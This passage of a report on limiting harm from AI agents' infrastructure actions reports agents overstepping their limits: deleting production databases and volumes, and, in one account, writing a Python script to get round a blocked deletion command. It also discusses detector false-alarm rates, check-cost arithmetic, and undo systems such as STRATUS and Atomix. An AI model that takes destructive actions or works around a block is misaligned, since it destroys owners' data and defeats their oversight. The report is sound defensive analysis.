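The new code Google released on 29 May caused no trouble in any region at first, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. When one arrived two weeks later, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program that approves requests crashed everywhere. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they read from.

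In November 2025, Cloudflare engineers made existing access to some database tables explicit, a change that looked harmless. It led to duplicate entries in a list used to detect bots. The list exceeded its limit of 200 entries, which crashed the software that routes customers' traffic. A program rebuilt the list every five minutes, sometimes correctly, so the network kept recovering and failing, and the engineers first suspected an attack. Most traffic was back after about three hours.

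Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications it serves for about 25 minutes. It made preventing such failures its top priority, in a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare). A change made under that programme caused the February 2026 outage. Engineers wanted to automate the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The new task was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selects them empty. The server returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

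An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Full recovery came just over six hours after the start. Tuber and Trumic explain that the staging data wasn't realistic enough, and that the tests covered a customer removing a block but not the task acting on its own. Owners often give agents clean-up work, which Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, describes as always dangerous because people are rarely completely sure that something is no longer in use.

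### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

An owner might hope to catch such cases by having a detector look at every action. But when harm is rare, even a good detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
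|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,085 warnings (about 0.9%) are right. A person who took 15 seconds to read each warning would need 42 hours to find those 95.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few harmful actions. Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful actions, fewer than 1% of its warnings would be right. It would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless actions for half of its warnings to be right. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and caught 83% of overreaching ones. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 17% of its blocks would be right.

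The owner can also limit the detector to types of action that cause harm more often. If one deletion in 20 is harmful, and the original detector checks only deletions, a third of its warnings will be right. But it will miss harm from actions that look harmless, such as Cloudflare's change to database permissions.

### How many agent failures were foreseeable

One could object that this matters little for now, because most recorded agent failures were simple and someone could have looked up the missing fact beforehand.

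Research on other kinds of task gives this some support. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required research. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The mistakes typically began about a fifth of the way through. However, the model was told that every run had failed, which makes overlooked evidence easier to spot.

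Hindsight affects how we judge the infrastructure cases too. Cloudflare's incomplete query was a single line that anyone on the team could have read, but before the outage nobody had a reason to read that line rather than thousands of others. A fairer test is whether a routine question, asked before every action of that type, would have exposed the problem. Asking "Which resource is this, and who uses it?" would have exposed the PocketOS mistake, and asking "What will this cost per day?" the DN42 one. In Cloudflare's case, no reasonable checklist for changing database permissions would have included the size of a bot-detection file.

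By that test, the reply holds for most of the agent failures described earlier, though less well for the lost backups. It will probably weaken as owners add previews, narrower permissions and routine checks. These will prevent more of the simple failures, so a larger share of the rest will resemble the outages at Google, AWS and Cloudflare.

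## Keeping actions small and reversible when prediction is uncertain

Some harmful actions will pass every preview, gate and forecast. An owner therefore has to decide which actions to check even when the forecast looks good, and can set up the account to limit the damage from a mistake.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of checking it first. An agent should run the action without review only if:

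p × L < c

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that reversibility "converts an error into a cost". Suppose checking a deletion takes the shop's owner a minute, worth $1, and losing the customers' orders would cost $50,000. If one deletion in 1,000 hits the wrong database, the expected loss per deletion is $50, so the owner should check each one. If the owner can always restore the orders from a backup, and the interruption costs $200, the expected loss falls to 20 cents and the agent can go ahead without a check.

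But restores sometimes fail. If 5% of them do, the average mistake costs 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,690. The expected loss is then $2.69 per deletion, so the check is worthwhile again. Skipping it makes sense only if fewer than about 1.6% of restores fail.

The probability p is usually uncertain too. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that only one deletion in 100,000 goes wrong, but sees a 10% chance that the rate is one in 100. The expected loss at the lower rate is 50 cents, which wouldn't justify a check. The expected loss across both possibilities is about $50, and nearly all of it comes from the higher rate.

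A clean record doesn't necessarily justify skipping the check either. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, gives a standard rule: after n independent trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. After 300 harmless deletions, p could still be 1%, for an expected loss of $500. The agent would need about 150,000 harmless deletions to lower the bound on expected loss to $1, the cost of a check.

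The same paper also covers checks that miss some harms. If r is the probability that the harm still gets through after a check, checking is worthwhile only if c + r × L < p × L. If the expected loss is $5, a check with the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment prevents 68 cents of it, which is less than the owner's minute is worth. A check with the reviewing model's 89% catch rate prevents $4.45.

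The simple rule also treats each action separately, whereas *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models mistakes that do more harm when later unreviewed actions build on them. In its illustrative example, the average harm is about a third of the cost of a check, so the simple rule would check nothing, but the lowest-cost policy checks about a fifth of actions.

An action can look safe on average and still risk a loss its owner couldn't survive. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore adds a second condition, that the probability of a loss above a chosen size must stay below a fixed limit.

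### Limits that still work when the forecast is wrong

AWS will not delete a database while deletion protection is on. Terraform has a similar setting, `prevent_destroy`, which makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource. Grigorev now uses both, though he points out in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that someone can still remove them from the command line. An agent's credential should therefore not allow it to change deletion protection. The AWS permission for that change also covers resizing the database, so the agent loses that ability too. Neither setting stops an agent from emptying the tables.

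Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has added the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays deleting a volume's backups. In *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asks Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and an employee replies that the deletion is permanent.

The delay doesn't cover deletions inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a whole group of tables asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself.

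A backup is much safer if the agent's credential can't reach it. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the data survived because the provider had a copy that the customer's credential couldn't delete. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but neither company had planned to rely on such a copy.

Grigorev now exports his database every night to files independent of both the database and Terraform. A separate program restores the latest automatic backup into a new database, runs a simple query on it and keeps the result for a day, so a broken backup shows up quickly. If the exported files are in the same AWS account as the database, an agent with full permissions could still delete them, so a second account would be safer. A nightly copy can also be missing up to a day's orders.

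Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do by mistake. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS token had Railway's widest scope, covering everything in the account. Even a token for a single project might have allowed the deletion, so an expiry date might have helped more, because an old token in a forgotten file would no longer have worked.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out each task's permissions from its text, because nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing up a task this way can be ambiguous. A request to "delete the old database" would still produce a credential that can delete a database.

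Keeping production in a separate account prevents an agent from reaching it with its ordinary credentials. InfoQ recommends one account for each agent workload. Grigorev told Rootly that he would separate development from production if he had a team, but that it would be too much work for one person. He kept a single AWS account and gave the new website its own Terraform project. He also mentioned a report of an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. This is a good reason to restrict what an agent can access instead of blocking individual commands.

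In a gradual rollout, a program applies a change to a small share of servers or visitors, measures the result, and then either continues or reverts the change. If an online shop gets 120 orders an hour and a new version breaks the checkout, the shop loses 20 orders in ten minutes with every visitor on the new version, but only one with 5% of visitors on it.

Automatic rollback can itself fail. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes two cases. In one, the program that measures the new version crashes, so the system records the rollout as failed but leaves the new version running. In the other, the rollback code crashes and the log wrongly records a successful rollback. A program should therefore check which version is running afterwards instead of relying on the log. Data is also harder to roll back than code. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring*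 (2018) notes that changes to a database's structure or contents may need manual repair.

| Limit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection | Would have saved the database | Would have saved it, if the token couldn't turn the protection off |
| Delayed deletion | Would have allowed a quick recovery | Would have allowed a quick recovery |
| Backup out of the agent's reach | Would have saved all but the newest data | Would have saved all but the newest data |
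| Narrow or short-lived credential | Would have blocked the deletion, if limited to the new website | Would have blocked it, if limited to web addresses or already expired |
| Separate account | Would have protected production | No help while a production token was within the agent's reach |
| Gradual rollout | No help, because one command deleted everything | No help, because one request deleted the volume |

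### Undo as a procedure

An agent can undo a series of changes only if it prepares before making them. A compensating action cancels the effect of an earlier action. For example, an agent can delete a server it has just created.

1. Record the state of everything the change will touch.
2. Pair each action with a compensating action. If an action has none, hold it back or ask a person.
3. Run the actions and keep a list of those that succeeded.
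4. Check that the system is no worse than before.
5. If it is worse, run the compensating actions in reverse order and check again.

Suppose the shop's agent moves the website to a larger server:

| Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Create the new server | Delete the new server |
| Send visitors to the new server | Send visitors to the old server |
| Stop the old server | Start the old server |

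If the new server turns out to be faulty, the agent starts the old one, sends visitors back to it and then deletes the new one. In the opposite order, it would delete the new server while visitors were still using it.

Undoing a change can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files and databases in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). When an agent restored a saved copy of a file, it erased edits that someone else had made since. When it deleted a table it had created, the database looked just as it had at the start, but a row that someone had added to the table was lost. Merging the two versions of a file preserved both sets of edits if they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

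Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo: a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are, and put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched. An agent that relies on such a list may therefore be wrong about what it can undo.

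*POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so a person can inspect them first. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### STRATUS: undo and try again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built this procedure into a system that repairs faults in cloud applications. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third repairs it, and a fourth undoes failed repairs. The repair agent works in transactions, groups of up to 20 commands that STRATUS either keeps or reverses as a whole. STRATUS measures severity as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines:

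keep the repair if severity after ≤ severity before; otherwise undo it

STRATUS allows severity to rise during a transaction. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state. STRATUS also refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

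The researchers tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems with GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retries helped little unless the agent first cleaned up after the failed attempt. STRATUS solved nine of 13 problems with this cleanup and three without it, a large difference even for such a small sample. It also solved 9 of 18 problems on another benchmark, but in eight of the 18 it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, and a real misconfiguration might persist.

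The guarantee that STRATUS won't leave the system worse depends on undoing actions exactly and measuring severity well. If the agent emptied the shop's order table, the database would still answer queries and might raise no alert, so STRATUS could keep the change. The guarantee also assumes that no one else changes the system during a repair. Li and colleagues handle concurrent changes in CloudWeaver with locks, which, for example, stop one agent from deleting a subnet while another is creating a server in it.

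### Holding back what nobody can undo

Some actions have no compensating action, so a transactional system has to delay them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until the whole transaction succeeds, and reports to the agent only that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

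Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, GPT-4.1 finished 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0–7% with six other recovery methods. A simpler method that replays the task from a saved checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%.

The difference was clearer in a test with 500 emails that should not have been sent. Atomix sent none of them, checkpoint replay sent 200, and a method using only compensating actions sent 400. All three delivered every valid email. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the invalid emails.

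*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds outgoing messages until the end of a task, then checks the task as a whole. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise it and post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but together they can expose the password. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test, compared with 14 for methods that the researchers adapted from existing defences.

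The shop could treat a deletion like the email in Atomix, so that the agent deletes the old database only after the new one has passed its tests. This wouldn't help if the agent had chosen the wrong database, such as `shop-main`. Atomix would still delete it at the end of the transaction unless the owner had added a check on whether the action made sense.

### What no undo restores

Deleting the DN42 servers stopped further charges but didn't return the money already spent, though AWS later chose to reduce the bill. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise treats an agent's tokens and working time as lost once it has used them.

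Some effects of an agent's actions can't be undone. An agent can't take back data it has disclosed, and although it can send a correction after a mistaken email, it can't make customers forget the first one. It also can't recover time lost to an outage, such as the Saturday that PocketOS's customers spent without their bookings. For these effects, the owner has to rely on limits set beforehand, such as spending caps, blocked network addresses and holds on outgoing messages.

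### What the limits cost

Limits could remove the benefit of autonomy if an agent must constantly stop for permission. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. These users weren't a random sample, and Anthropic sells the product, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much manual approval slows work.

Frequent interruptions also lead people to turn protection off. Anthropic's figures show that, before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users had either disabled the checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

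Asking for approval only when an action is hard to reverse may not reduce interruptions much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs under different approval policies. Asking before every change would have caused 1,895 interruptions, about 1.6 per run. Their own policy, based on reversibility and possible data leaks, would have caused 1,904. Automatic file backups would have prevented only one of those.

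Limits that don't require a person's approval are less of a burden. Deletion protection causes no delay until someone tries to delete something. Atomix needs about 17 lines of code for each tool. Isolation takes more upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, as Anthropic notes about sandboxes.

An undo can let an agent solve more problems on its own. STRATUS solved two problems with a single attempt and nine when it could undo its actions and retry, though retrying took about 11 times as long and cost five times as much. This result comes from a benchmark. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found that studies of agent reliability relied mainly on code repositories and test systems, with very little evidence from production.
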